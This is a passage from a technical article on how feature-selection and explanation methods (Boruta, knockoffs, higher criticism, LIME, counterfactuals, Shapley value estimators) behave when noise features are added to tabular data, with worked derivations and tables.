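The contest drew 78 research groups and scored entries first on accuracy, then on the number of features selected, and then on the share of probes among those features. The winning entry, by Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang, used 80 per cent of the features on average, and 48 per cent of those were probes. Its error rate, averaged over the two classes and the five datasets, was 6.8 per cent in the first round. Another entry by Neal used under 5 per cent of the features, of which 3 per cent were probes, and had an error rate of 8.2 per cent. Good accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model has ignored the noise, although the winners condensed their inputs to a few hundred before classifying,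 so the probes did not enter the classifier as thousands of separate columns.

Only one group in the organisers' survey added its own random columns to track how many useless features it was selecting. Hameed and colleagues later did the same.

### Shuffled copies

Kursa and Rudnicki's *Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* (2010) turned that practice into a standard tool. Boruta repeatedly fits a random forest and removes the features that a statistical test shows to be less relevant than random probes. The package is still in use, and the page for the version released in May, Kursa and Rudnicki's *Boruta* (2026), describes the probes as "shadows", which are shuffled copies of the real features. According to the manual, CRAN's *Package {Boruta}*, each run records the highest, average and lowest importance among the shadows. Boruta classifies every feature as confirmed, rejected or tentative.

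A shuffled copy has the same values as the original, so it keeps the mean, the spread, the number of distinct values and the share of zeros. An N(0,1) column keeps none of these unless the original is standard normal. Shuffling therefore removes most of the problems of scale and type, as long as one compares each feature with its own copy. If the cut-off is the highest score among all the shuffled copies, a yes-or-no feature is still compared with copies of continuous features.

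Shuffling a feature also breaks its links to the other features. A useless feature that correlates with a useful one can therefore outscore its own shadow. This is not necessarily an error by Boruta's standard, because the package is designed to find all relevant features, including redundant ones.

### Knockoffs

Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced knockoffs for linear regression, and later work extended them to other models. A knockoff is a synthetic feature that is paired with a real one and has the same correlations with the other features. It must be constructed without using the target, and swapping any real feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. Independent N(0,1) columns meet the swapping condition only if the real features are also independent and standard normal.

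The procedure trains a model on the real features and their knockoffs together. For each feature j it computes a difference Wⱼ, such as the importance of the feature minus the importance of its knockoff. Suppose feature j is conditionally null, so that it adds nothing about the target once the other features are known. Swapping it with its knockoff then changes nothing about the data's distribution but reverses the sign of Wⱼ, so Wⱼ is as likely to be positive as negative. The number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t therefore estimates how many null features have Wⱼ ≥ t. The procedure picks the smallest t > 0 for which

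(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of features with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects the features with Wⱼ ≥ t. For example, if 30 features lie above t and 2 lie below −t, the ratio is 3/30, which is just low enough for q = 0.1.

The theorem guarantees that the false discovery rate, the expected share of null features among those selected, is at most q. The result holds for any number of null features and for almost any importance score, including one from an overfitted model, provided training treats each feature and its knockoff alike. The four-column cut-off has no comparable guarantee, because the number of null features that pass it grows with the number of null features in the table.

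The main difficulty is that the procedure requires knowing the joint distribution of the features, which is hard to estimate in a wide table, although rows without labels can help. The 1 in the numerator is also a problem for tables with few features, such as German Credit with 20, because at q = 0.1 it forces the procedure to select at least ten features or none.

### Atypical rows

One cut-off for a whole table can hide groups of rows in which noise matters more than usual. In the credit-scoring example from *SUBPLEX*, which used a table of 6,600 real applicants with 37 features, noise features got larger attributions in atypical cases. According to the domain expert, a small, unusual group has little influence on the network's gradients during training, so the network doesn't learn a proper rule for it. In response, the expert considered generating more applicants of the same kind.

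This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. *SUBPLEX* compares the lengths of bars in a chart and gives no error estimates. It also forms the groups by clustering the attributions, including those of the noise features, so rows with high attributions to noise will tend to end up together even if those attributions are high by chance. A better test would form the groups without the noise attributions and then check whether the difference reappears with a new draw of the noise.

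In interviews about the system, five data scientists also saw surprisingly high attributions for features that the developers had scrambled. They suspected overfitting, leaked information about the target, or a faulty explanation method.

### Fifty thousand noise features

For some scores, theory gives the distribution under pure noise, so one can calculate a cut-off without adding any columns. Moryoussef and Kipnis (2026), in *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features*, take this approach and use noise features only as a stress test. They first test each feature separately for differences between the classes, which gives it a p-value. Useless features have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so among d of them the j-th smallest, πⱼ, should be about j/d. The "higher criticism" score measures how far it falls short:

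HC(j) = √d · (j/d − πⱼ) / √((j/d)(1 − j/d))

The method finds the j with the highest score in the lower half of the list and keeps the features up to j. Moryoussef and Kipnis tried it on five real biological tables with 36 to 130 rows. The widest had 46,120 columns of gene expression measurements from mouse hearts, and the task was to tell which of eight times of day a sample came from. Logistic regression was right 32 per cent of the time with all the features and 76 per cent with the roughly 460 the method kept.

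The stress test added between 1,000 and 50,000 N(0,1) columns and retrained the classifier. New columns were drawn for every cross-validation fold, after the training and test rows were separated and before features were selected, so the selection never used the test rows and no single lucky draw could affect all the folds. Selecting features first still gave an advantage with a substantial number of noise columns.

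Adding the same number of noise columns to different tables creates very different tests. Adding 50,000 roughly doubles the width of the mouse heart table but makes the narrowest table, which has 117 features, 428 times as wide. About 500 of the 50,000 columns will have p-values below 0.01 by chance, so a fixed threshold at that level would admit more noise columns than the narrowest table has real features. The higher criticism threshold adapts to the table's width because its formula includes the total number of columns.

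The typical standard deviation of the real features ranges from 0.3 in one table to 511 in another. This difference in scale matters less here than in many padding tests, because the per-feature tests don't depend on units and the classifiers standardise their inputs.

The stress test measures accuracy, not explanations, and stable accuracy doesn't mean the method excluded the noise features. In Moryoussef and Kipnis's simulations, the higher criticism threshold selected many useless features because it is designed to classify well, not to keep the rate of false discoveries low.

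## LIME and counterfactual explanations as noise features are added

LIME varies every column of the row it explains, so adding noise features changes its procedure even in a fixed-model test.

### How LIME explains one row

The documentation of the LIME package lists the default settings for tables, and Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the algorithm in detail. For a case with d continuous features, it works as follows:

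1. Cut each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of the training data.
2. Create 5,000 artificial rows. For each feature, pick one of the four bins at random and draw a value inside it from a truncated normal distribution fitted to the training values in that bin.
3. Run the model on the artificial rows.
4. Recode each row as d zeros and ones, with a 1 wherever the row falls in the same bin as the case.
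5. Give each row the weight exp(−D²/(2ν²)). Here D is the Euclidean distance between the recoded row and the recoded case, so D² is the number of features in a different bin. The kernel width ν is 0.75√d.
6. Fit a weighted ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) to the model's outputs, and report the coefficients of ten features.

Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), about 15 per cent wider than in the documentation, which makes little difference here.

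Users can also turn off the binning. LIME then draws each feature from a normal distribution with the training mean and standard deviation, and measures D on the standardised values. By default, these draws centre on the training mean rather than on the case being explained, so only the weights make the fit local.

### How a local fit becomes global

If LIME's binning is off and all features, real and noise, are standard normal, then in a feature where the case has the value c, the squared difference between the case and an artificial row has mean 1 + c² and variance 2 + 4c². In a typical case c² averages 1, so the squared distance D² over all d features has mean 2d and variance 6d. The ratio of its standard deviation to its mean is √(6d)/(2d), or about 1.22/√d. As d grows, this ratio shrinks, and the artificial rows' distances from the case become nearly equal relative to their average.

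With ν = 0.75√d, the weights become nearly equal too. As a simple model of the effect on the explanation, suppose the prediction is x², where x is the only real feature, and the case being explained has x = 1, where the true slope is 2. Weighting standard normal draws by a normal kernel around 1 gives a normal distribution with mean 1/(1 + ν²). The best linear fit to x² under that distribution has a slope of 2/(1 + ν²).

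| Total features | Relative spread of D² | Weight one standard deviation nearer than average, relative to the weight at average distance | LIME's expected slope for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 12% | 1.24 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 1.07 | 0.004 |

With no noise features the slope would be 1.28. With 999 of them, LIME assigns almost no effect to the only feature the model uses, although the model has not changed. The near-zero slope correctly describes the trend over the whole population, where x² rises as often as it falls, rather than the trend near the point being explained.

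The slope shrinks partly because distances concentrate, but also because the default width ν grows with √d, from 0.75 standard deviations with one feature to almost 24 with 1,000. If ν stayed fixed, adding independent noise features would not change the expected slope, because the weight is a product of one factor per feature, and the noise features' factors have the same distribution whatever the value of x.

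At a fixed width, the effective sample size shrinks as features are added. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted rows that a weighted sample is worth, calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. At a fixed width of 0.75, the 5,000 rows are worth about 3,000 with one feature and roughly 30 with ten. Beyond 20 features, a handful of rows hold nearly all the weight. The default width keeps the effective sample large, but the fit is no longer local. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the same two extremes. LIME fits one simple model to the whole function when the width is very large, and with binning, a very small width leaves only rows from the case's own bins, so the fit is a constant.

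With the default binning, LIME's weighting is less local to begin with, so noise features can reduce its locality less. Weights range from 1, for a row that matches the case in every bin, down to exp(−1/1.125), or 0.41, for a row that differs in every bin. This minimum is the same for any d, because such a row has D² = d. The average row differs in three quarters of the bins and has a weight of about 0.51.

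For an additive model, which is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the width ν cancels out of Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the expected coefficient. The formula simplifies to the feature's average contribution in the case's bin minus its average contribution in the other three bins. Adding noise features changes those coefficients only through sampling error, so turning on binning would remove the problem in the x² example.

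Noise features still lower LIME's coefficients for features that interact. Suppose the model outputs 1 when two features are both in the same bins as the case, and 0 otherwise. Starting from the case, moving either feature to another bin changes the output from 1 to 0. LIME's expected coefficient for each feature is 1/(1 + 3q), where q = exp(−1/(2ν²)) is the penalty for one differing bin. This is 0.34 with only the two real features and 0.25 with 998 noise features added, which is what an unweighted fit would give. The drop is small because the fit was already far from local without the noise features.

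### Many small errors

The other effect of padding is sampling error in LIME's coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficient of a feature the model doesn't use approaches zero as the number of artificial rows grows. With a finite number of rows, the coefficient scatters around zero.

The linear fit cannot reproduce the model exactly, and the residual acts like random error. If the residual has a standard deviation of 0.2, the features are standardised and not binned, and the weights are nearly equal, the standard error of a noise coefficient is about 0.2/√5,000, or 0.0028. The coefficient's average absolute size is 0.8 times that, or 0.0023. The table compares these errors with the coefficients of four real features, each equal to 0.1.

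| Noise features | Typical size of the largest noise coefficient | Sum of absolute noise coefficients | Noise share of total attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.23 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 2.3 | 85% |

Every noise feature has a coefficient much smaller in magnitude than those of the real features, so the ranking of the real features is unaffected, but together the noise features make up most of the total. This result would count as a failure in a padding test that reported only the noise share, and as a success in one that reported only the best rank of a noise feature. Fitting 1,000 coefficients at once also raises the error somewhat, so the sum is closer to 2.5. The errors grow much faster as the number of features approaches 5,000. Beyond that point, the data alone no longer determine the coefficients, which then also depend on the ridge penalty.

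LIME draws 5,000 artificial rows by default, however many features the table has, so adding noise features increases the error rather than the number of calls to the model. Drawing 100 times as many rows would cut the errors to a tenth.

The residual also depends on the model. If the model is exactly linear and binning is turned off, the fit leaves no residual, and even 1,000 noise features get coefficients of practically zero. With binning on, even a linear model leaves a residual, because values vary within a bin. For a curved model without binning, the two effects compound, since a global fit usually leaves a larger residual than a local one.

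Because the explanation is limited to ten features, a table with four real features and 1,000 noise features gets an explanation with at least six noise features, however small their coefficients. By default, LIME ranks features by the absolute value of the coefficient times the case's value. Without binning, a real feature with a coefficient of 0.1 scores only 0.005 if the case is 0.05 standard deviations from the mean. Dozens of the 1,000 noise features would score higher, and the real feature would drop out of the explanation.

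### Evidence on wide tables

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) is an early report of the problem in credit scoring. The researchers trained a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, on 100 features of real credit data. The model predicted well, but LIME gave most features small and nearly equal coefficients. Visani and colleagues blame this on the concentration of distances. They point out that LIME computes the weights before it selects features, so limiting the explanation to a few features does not help. They advise reducing the number of features before training.

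The example fits the theory, but it doesn't test the effect of adding noise features. Nobody knows which of the 100 features the model needed, and a model that spreads its predictions over many weak features should get many small coefficients. Training a model on ten features, keeping it fixed while adding 90 noise features that it ignores, and checking whether the coefficients of the original ten flatten would settle the question.

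Visani and colleagues also propose a score that such a test could use. They run LIME repeatedly on the same case and compute the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. In the example with four real features, 1,000 noise features and ten places in the explanation, two runs with the default binning would both select the four real features but would almost never agree on the other six, so the score would be about 40 per cent. A user might conclude that the explanation is unreliable, even though its useful part, the four real features, is the same in every run.

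Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, offer a measure that concentrates on the top of the ranking. They run an explanation method 50 times on a case and estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution over the runs. Two features count as separated if their distributions overlap little, which the measure expresses as

distance = 1 − (area under the lower of the two curves) / (area under the higher of the two curves).

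An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which the top k features are all a distance of at least 0.9 from one another. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation reach that distance when their means are about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

In one experiment, Conti and colleagues simulated tables with 2,000 rows and either 5 or 10 independent N(0,1) features, trained a random forest and ran LIME on 50 test cases. Rankings were generally more stable with 5 features. However, every feature was informative, with true coefficients spaced evenly between a minimum and 1. For a minimum of 0.4, the gap between neighbouring coefficients is 0.15 with 5 features and 0.07 with 10. The smaller gaps could explain the whole difference in stability, which also fell when they narrowed the range of coefficients without changing the number of features.

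Adding noise features doesn't change the gaps between real features, so a padding test could give quite different results. In the example with 1,000 noise features, real coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09 would be 3.5 standard errors apart and would still count as separated. Two noise features have the same expected coefficient, so they can't both be in a stable top k. A long tail of noise therefore has little effect on the measure, which is a strength if users read only the top of the list.

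Conti and colleagues also compared LIME with SHAP on four real datasets, using the same number of samples for both. With a random forest, SHAP was more stable than LIME for every case in two datasets, and for 64 and 84 per cent of cases in the other two. They stress that a completely wrong explanation can be perfectly stable, so this does not show that SHAP was more accurate.

### When a stable method overrates irrelevant features

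Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) found in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* that LIME overrates irrelevant features, and that noise and correlation affect it less than they affect most other methods. These findings look contradictory at first, but the warning above helps reconcile them.

Ayad and colleagues added noise by flipping labels rather than adding columns. They simulated 24 datasets, each with 1,000 rows and two normally distributed features. In half of the datasets, the label was the exclusive-or of the two features, so both were relevant. In the other half, it was a negation of the first feature, so the second was irrelevant. They varied the correlation between the features from 0 to 1 and flipped 0, 25 or 50 per cent of the labels. They then explained decision trees with six methods and rescaled each pair of attributions to sum to 1.

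LIME gave the two features comparable importance in both kinds of data. A method that always assigned half the importance to each feature would be right about the exclusive-or and badly wrong about the negation, and its output would not change with flipped labels or correlation. Insensitivity to the data can therefore produce both findings.

It is less clear why LIME overrated the second feature. In eight of the twelve negation datasets, the tree's impurity importance for that feature was at most 0.03, so the tree hardly used it. Garreau and von Luxburg's theorem implies that LIME's coefficient should then be close to zero, and the sampling error is tiny with two features and 5,000 artificial rows. Something else, perhaps different settings, must have contributed. In the other four datasets, half the labels were flipped, which made them purely random. The trees did split on the second feature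 in those datasets, so attributing importance to it was at least partly accurate.

LIME's stability also depends on what one varies. Ayad and colleagues measured how much explanations differ between similar cases, and LIME did worst of the six methods on the simulated data. The binning would lead one to expect this, because similar cases can get very different explanations if they fall on either side of a bin boundary. Explanations for cases in the same bins differ only through sampling error.

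The advice to avoid LIME for data with irrelevant features is based on tables with only two features. That is weak evidence, and it doesn't show what happens as the number of irrelevant features grows.

*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* comes closer to a padding test. It uses two real datasets, one of card payments with 30 features and one of network connections with 41. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it, and an anomaly is a row that it reproduces badly. The researchers replaced the values of a randomly chosen feature with uniform random values from its original range, then retrained the autoencoder on normal rows. This is a refit test, but the number of features stays the same.

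Each explanation listed the features with the largest reconstruction errors, followed by the features to which SHAP or LIME attributed those errors. The score was one divided by the position of the noise feature, so a lower score meant that the noise feature came later in the list. LIME ranked the noise feature significantly higher than KernelSHAP did on both datasets, whichever rule the researchers used to decide how many features to list.

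The consistency is impressive, but the test cannot show which method was more accurate. Random numbers are hard to compress, so the noise feature may have had a large reconstruction error and entered the list before either method was applied. This would affect both methods equally, so it cannot explain the difference between them. But the retrained autoencoder may also have used the noise feature to reconstruct the other features. If it did, the method that ranked the noise feature higher could have been the more faithful one.

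### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a case that would flip the model's prediction. A rejected loan applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have been enough for approval. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) write this as a minimisation problem: find the input x′ closest to the case x such that the model gives x′ the desired prediction.

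In a fixed-model test, the closest counterfactual leaves every noise feature unchanged, because changing a feature the model doesn't use increases the distance without affecting the prediction. Only an approximate search that stops too early could return a counterfactual that changes a noise feature.

In a refit test, overfitting gives the noise features small weights, and the counterfactual depends on the distance measure. For example, a linear model might have a weight of 1 on one real feature and 0.05 on each of 400 noise features. Least squares would typically produce noise weights of that size with 800 rows and an error standard deviation of 1. Suppose the model's score must rise by 1 to flip the prediction.

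The smallest Euclidean change is proportional to the weights. The squared weights sum to 1 + 400 × 0.05² = 2, so the real feature changes by 1/2 and each noise feature by 0.05/2 = 0.025. The real feature contributes 0.25 to the squared length of the change, as do the 400 noise features combined. The applicant would learn that half the required change in income is enough if all 400 noise features also shift slightly.

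The counterfactual that minimises the sum of absolute changes alters only the real feature, because raising the score by 1 requires a change of 1 in that feature or 20 in a noise feature. The absolute changes in the Euclidean solution sum to 0.5 + 400 × 0.025 = 10.5.

| Distance minimised | Change in the real feature | Change in each noise feature |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 1 | 0 |

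Both counterfactuals correctly describe the same overfitted model. The second hides the overfitting, which is convenient for the applicant but unhelpful for a developer looking for faults. If the real feature can't be changed, like a date of birth, the counterfactual has to change only the noise.

Artelt and colleagues study how counterfactuals vary with the number of features. They add N(0,1) noise to every value of a case, compute the closest counterfactual again and measure how far it has moved. For a linear classifier with d features, the expected squared Euclidean distance between the two counterfactuals is d − 1. This is because the closest counterfactual is the point where a perpendicular from the case meets the decision boundary. The boundary has d − 1 dimensions, and the random shift has variance 1 in each.

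Artelt and colleagues call this a "curse of dimensionality", but the case itself moves slightly more than its counterfactual, by an expected squared distance of d. The recommended change, which is what a user acts on, is far more stable. It is always perpendicular to the boundary, so only the part of the random shift in that direction affects it, and it moves by an expected squared distance of 1 for any number of features.

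Their experiment on dimension used simulated data with two slightly overlapping classes, each drawn from a spherical normal distribution. They trained a decision tree and a model that assigns each case to the class of the nearest prototype, both non-linear classifiers, on data with increasing numbers of dimensions. For both, the median sum of absolute differences between the original and the new counterfactual rose with the number of dimensions. The extra dimensions were further coordinates of the two distributions, not columns known to be unrelated to the class, and the size of the random shift also rose as dimensions were added.

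Results on three real datasets suggest how much of such a rise comes from the shift alone. Shifting each of d features by an N(0,1) draw moves a case by a total of about 0.8d, since the average absolute value of a draw is about 0.8. The table compares this total with the median distance between counterfactuals for softmax regression, a linear classifier. The last column gives the distance for "plausible" counterfactuals, which must also lie where the data for the desired class are dense.

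| Dataset | Features | Expected movement of the case | Movement of the closest counterfactual | Movement of the plausible counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 1.9 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 22.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 51.1 | 53.7 | 48.8 |

The closest counterfactuals moved about as far as the cases did, so most of the apparent instability in tables with many noise features is the added noise carried over into the counterfactuals. A better measure for this kind of test would compare the changes that the counterfactuals recommend, counting only the real features.

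Artelt and colleagues recommend plausible counterfactuals because they moved less with every model and dataset. But when noise features are added to a table, the density requirement applies to them too. A case with unusual noise values may lie in a sparse region, and its plausible counterfactual would then have to move those values towards the average, even if the model ignores them.

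## Shapley value estimates as noise features are added

As columns are added to a table, LIME's expected coefficients can change even if the model stays the same, but exact Shapley values don't. If the model ignores the added columns, those columns get a value of zero and every other feature keeps its value. Any change in a SHAP explanation during a fixed-model test is therefore an estimation error. The size of the error and the features it affects depend on the estimation method.

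### The formula

Pick one row. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep that row's values and the other features take theirs from background rows, which are other rows of the table. With d features in total, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j. The first bracket is the probability that a random order of the features puts exactly the members of S before j. The formula is thus feature j's average contribution over all d! orders.

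For example, take a model with two features, where v is 0 with no features, 3 with feature 1, 2 with feature 2 and 6 with both. Feature 1 contributes 3 if it comes first and 6 − 2 = 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. Feature 2 contributes 2 if it comes first and 6 − 3 = 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. The two values add up to 6. Together the features produce 1 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley values split this interaction equally.

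Adding an unused feature 3 gives six possible orders:

| Order | Feature 1 contributes | Feature 2 contributes | Feature 3 contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

### Why an unused feature changes nothing

The same holds for any model. If feature z is unused, v(S ∪ {z}) = v(S) for every set S, so z contributes zero in every order. The contribution of a real feature j depends only on which real features come before it. Deleting z from a random order of d + 1 features leaves every order of the other d features equally likely, because each can arise in d + 1 ways, one for each position of z. Feature j's average contribution therefore stays the same. Repeating the argument covers any number of noise features.

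The weights in the formula confirm this. For a set S of s real features, the weights of S and S ∪ {z} in the wider table add up to the old weight of S:

s!(d − s)!/(d + 1)! + (s + 1)!(d − s − 1)!/(d + 1)! = s!(d − s − 1)!/d!

The proof doesn't apply to tests that retrain the network with the noise features, since the retrained network may use them. It also doesn't apply to correlated columns if the value function v conditions on the values of the known features.

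### Exact methods

Computing the formula directly requires v for all 2^d feature sets, which means 1,024 sets with 10 features and more than 10³⁰ with 100. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) report in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* that direct computation could handle at most 20 features in 20 seconds.

Exact methods for trees avoid this by using the tree's structure. Their running time depends on the tree's depth and number of leaves, so columns that the tree never splits on add almost nothing to it and get Shapley values of exactly zero.

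Mohammadi and colleagues' method, PKeX-Shapley, computes exact Shapley values for another family of models, which includes support vector machines with the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel. These models predict from the similarity between rows, which is a product of one factor per feature. The method treats a feature as absent by replacing its factor with 1, so it needs no background rows to define v. Its run time grows with the square of the number of features. On simulated tables of 500 rows, one explanation took about 0.01 seconds with 50 features and 2.7 seconds with 1,000.

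Rounding errors can make an algorithm fail even if it is exact in theory. Mohammadi and colleagues also tested two interpolation methods like those used for trees, checking whether the attributions added up to the prediction minus the baseline. With 20 features, the discrepancy was below 0.001 for both. With 100 features, it exceeded 10 million for one and 10²² for the other, while PKeX-Shapley's stayed near 10⁻¹². The problem comes from the degree of the polynomial being interpolated. For these kernel models with d features, the degree is d − 1, but for a tree it is only the tree's depth, so adding unused columns to a fixed tree doesn't cause the problem.

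### Sampling whole orders

For models with no exact method for computing Shapley values, one can estimate them by sampling random feature orders. For each order, one reveals the features one at a time, computes v after each step and records the change. This takes d + 1 evaluations of v and gives one contribution for every feature. If the background rows stay the same throughout the order, revealing a feature the model does not use does not change v, so that feature's estimate is exactly zero.

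The noise features still add evaluations to each order. With d features, B evaluations are enough for B/(d + 1) orders, and the standard error of an average is proportional to one over the square root of the number of orders. By the proof above, adding noise features doesn't change the spread of a real feature's contributions. Going from 10 features to 1,000 with the same B therefore multiplies the standard error of the real attributions by √(1,001/11), or about 9.5. Keeping the original accuracy would take 91 times as many evaluations.

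In the two-feature example, feature 1 contributes 3 or 4 with equal probability, so the standard deviation of its contribution is 0.5. If unused features bring the total to 10, 100,000 evaluations cover about 9,100 feature orders, and the standard error of feature 1's Shapley value estimate is 0.005. With 1,000 features, the same number of evaluations covers only 100 orders, and the standard error is 0.05.

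As noise features are added, the real features' attributions become less and less accurate, while the noise features' share of total attribution is zero at every width. A padding test that scored only the noise would therefore miss the problem, but Kendall's tau for the real features or the variation between runs could reveal it.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP uses weighted regression to fit attributions whose sum over each sampled feature set S is as close as possible to v(S). All the attributions must also add up to the prediction minus the baseline. The weight on a set of s features is proportional to 1/[C(d, s) · s · (d − s)], where d is the total number of features and C(d, s) is the number of sets of size s. If the regression includes every set, it returns the exact Shapley values.

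When the regression uses only some of the feature sets, an unused feature can get a non-zero value. In the example with three features, suppose the sample contains only {1} and {2}. The regression assigns 3 to feature 1 and 2 to feature 2, and because the total has to be 6, the unused feature 3 gets the remaining 1. If the sample contains {1, 3} and {2, 3} instead, the attributions are 4, 3 and −1. Both times, the regression misallocates the interaction between features 1 and 2. Both results add up to 6, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

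Using all four sets gives the correct values of 3.5, 2.5 and 0. The sets form two complementary pairs, {1} with {2, 3} and {2} with {1, 3}. Sampling in such pairs removes every error caused by two-feature interactions, if there are enough pairs to determine all the attributions. For each set S, the regression then effectively fits the average of v(S) and the drop in output when S is removed from the full set, which splits each two-feature interaction equally between its features. Interactions among three or more features can still cause errors. If the model has no interactions, even unpaired sampling gives exact values once the sampled sets are enough to determine them.

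Suppose KernelSHAP uses unpaired sampling, drawing sets independently with probabilities proportional to their weights, and the only interaction is one of size 1 between features 1 and 2. When B is much larger than d, the standard error is approximately √(H/(3B)) for features 1 and 2 and √(H/(6B)) for every unused feature, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). H grows slowly, from 2.8 with 10 features to 7.5 with 1,000. The table compares the two estimators at 100,000 evaluations of v.

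| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled orders: error of feature 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Sampled orders: error of each noise feature | 0 | 0 |
| Regression: error of feature 1 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Regression: error of each noise feature | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Regression: noise share of total attribution | 0.2% | about 30% |

With 1,000 features, the regression is ten times as accurate as the other estimator for feature 1, but it assigns almost a third of the total attribution to the noise features. A padding test that reported only the noise share would therefore rank the other estimator higher, even though it is less accurate for the informative features.

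Software can also select a few features before the final regression. This gives most noise features a Shapley estimate of exactly zero but may also remove weak real features. Anyone reporting a padding test of KernelSHAP should therefore state how many feature sets the software sampled, whether it sampled them in pairs and whether it selected features first.

### Experiments on wider tables

Mohammadi and colleagues measured the regression error directly. They simulated tables with 1,000 rows and 10, 20, 30 or 50 independent N(0,1) features. The target was a linear function of the features plus a little random error. They trained a support vector model with an RBF kernel on each table, then compared exact Shapley values from PKeX-Shapley with estimates from a KernelSHAP-style regression on paired samples. Both methods used the same value function v, so the differences come only from sampling.

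| Features | Feature sets sampled | Sum of relative errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | about 0.005 |
| 50 | 200 | above 9 |
| 50 | 10,000 | above 1 |
| 50 | 100,000 | about 0.05 |

The error measure adds up the relative errors of all the features, so it would rise with the number of features even if each attribution stayed equally accurate. The average error per feature still increases greatly, from 0.05 per cent with ten features to 18 per cent with 50, where the total error is 9. The last drop in the table is puzzling because ten times as many samples cut the error to a twentieth, when they would normally cut a sampling error only to about a third.

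The researchers retrained the model at every width, and none of the features was added noise. An RBF kernel multiplies together one factor per feature, so a wider table also produces interactions among more features, the kind that paired sampling doesn't remove. Adding features that a fixed model doesn't use would create no interactions, so the error would probably grow much less.

The next experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues did include useless features. Each simulated table had 1,000 rows and 50 features, 17 of which affected the target. The target was a polynomial of degree 5, a polynomial of degree 10, or exp(−Σx²), with the sum taken over the 17 active features. They trained a support vector model on all 50 features and counted how many of the 17 each explanation method ranked in its top 17. A random ranking would find 34 per cent of them on average. PKeX-Shapley did as well as or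 better than the other methods on all three targets, while three of the four competitors found fewer active features as the target became more complex. PKeX-Shapley also took just over two seconds per explanation, compared with about 30 seconds for the sampling methods when they used 500 feature sets.

The result is hard to attribute to exact computation alone, because the competitors also defined absent features differently, using 100 background rows. The model could use all 50 features, so a method that ranked a useless feature highly may have described the model correctly. If the features were standard normal, as in the first experiment, the third target's value in a typical row would be about one ten-millionth, which would leave a model almost nothing to learn from.

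Shapley value estimates can also be wrong when a table has few features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, trained decision trees on six datasets with yes-or-no features and compared the SHAP library's feature rankings with exact ones. The rankings agreed completely for only 113 of 3,200 rows (3.5 per cent). The datasets had at most 10 features, few enough for a regression to use every feature set, so the disagreements need not come from sampling too few sets. The library worked from a sample of rows, while the exact values assumed that all possible rows were equally likely. Small errors can also break ties between features with equal Shapley values, which changes the ranking without changing the attributions much.

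Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) trained a neural network, ExplainerPFN, to estimate Shapley values without access to the model being explained. The training data were simulated tables for which they had computed Shapley values. Given a new table and a model's predictions, ExplainerPFN outputs attributions for every row. It must infer from the data which features the model uses, because it can't alter a column and check whether the prediction changes.

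On simulated tables with 1,000 rows, the accuracy of Fonseca and Stoyanovich's network declined as the number of features grew. With 50 features, its values had an average correlation of only 0.13 with KernelSHAP's over ten tables. The columns came from random causal graphs, in which features can influence one another, rather than from adding independent noise to a fixed table. The network had been trained mainly on narrow tables, with far fewer than 50 features. KernelSHAP's own errors at that width may also have lowered the correlation.

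On 11 real datasets with 4 to 10 features, the rank correlation between the number of features and ExplainerPFN's accuracy was −0.83. This is weak evidence that the number of features itself affects accuracy, because there were only 11 datasets and they differed in many other ways. In simulated tables with 2 to 20 features, a related network that received ten ready-made explanations of the model usually became more accurate as features were added. Lack of information about the model may therefore affect accuracy more than the number of features does.

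### Irrelevant features with non-zero Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva also object that exact Shapley values can give importance to irrelevant features. They use "irrelevant" in a narrower sense, so this does not contradict the proof that unused features get zero.

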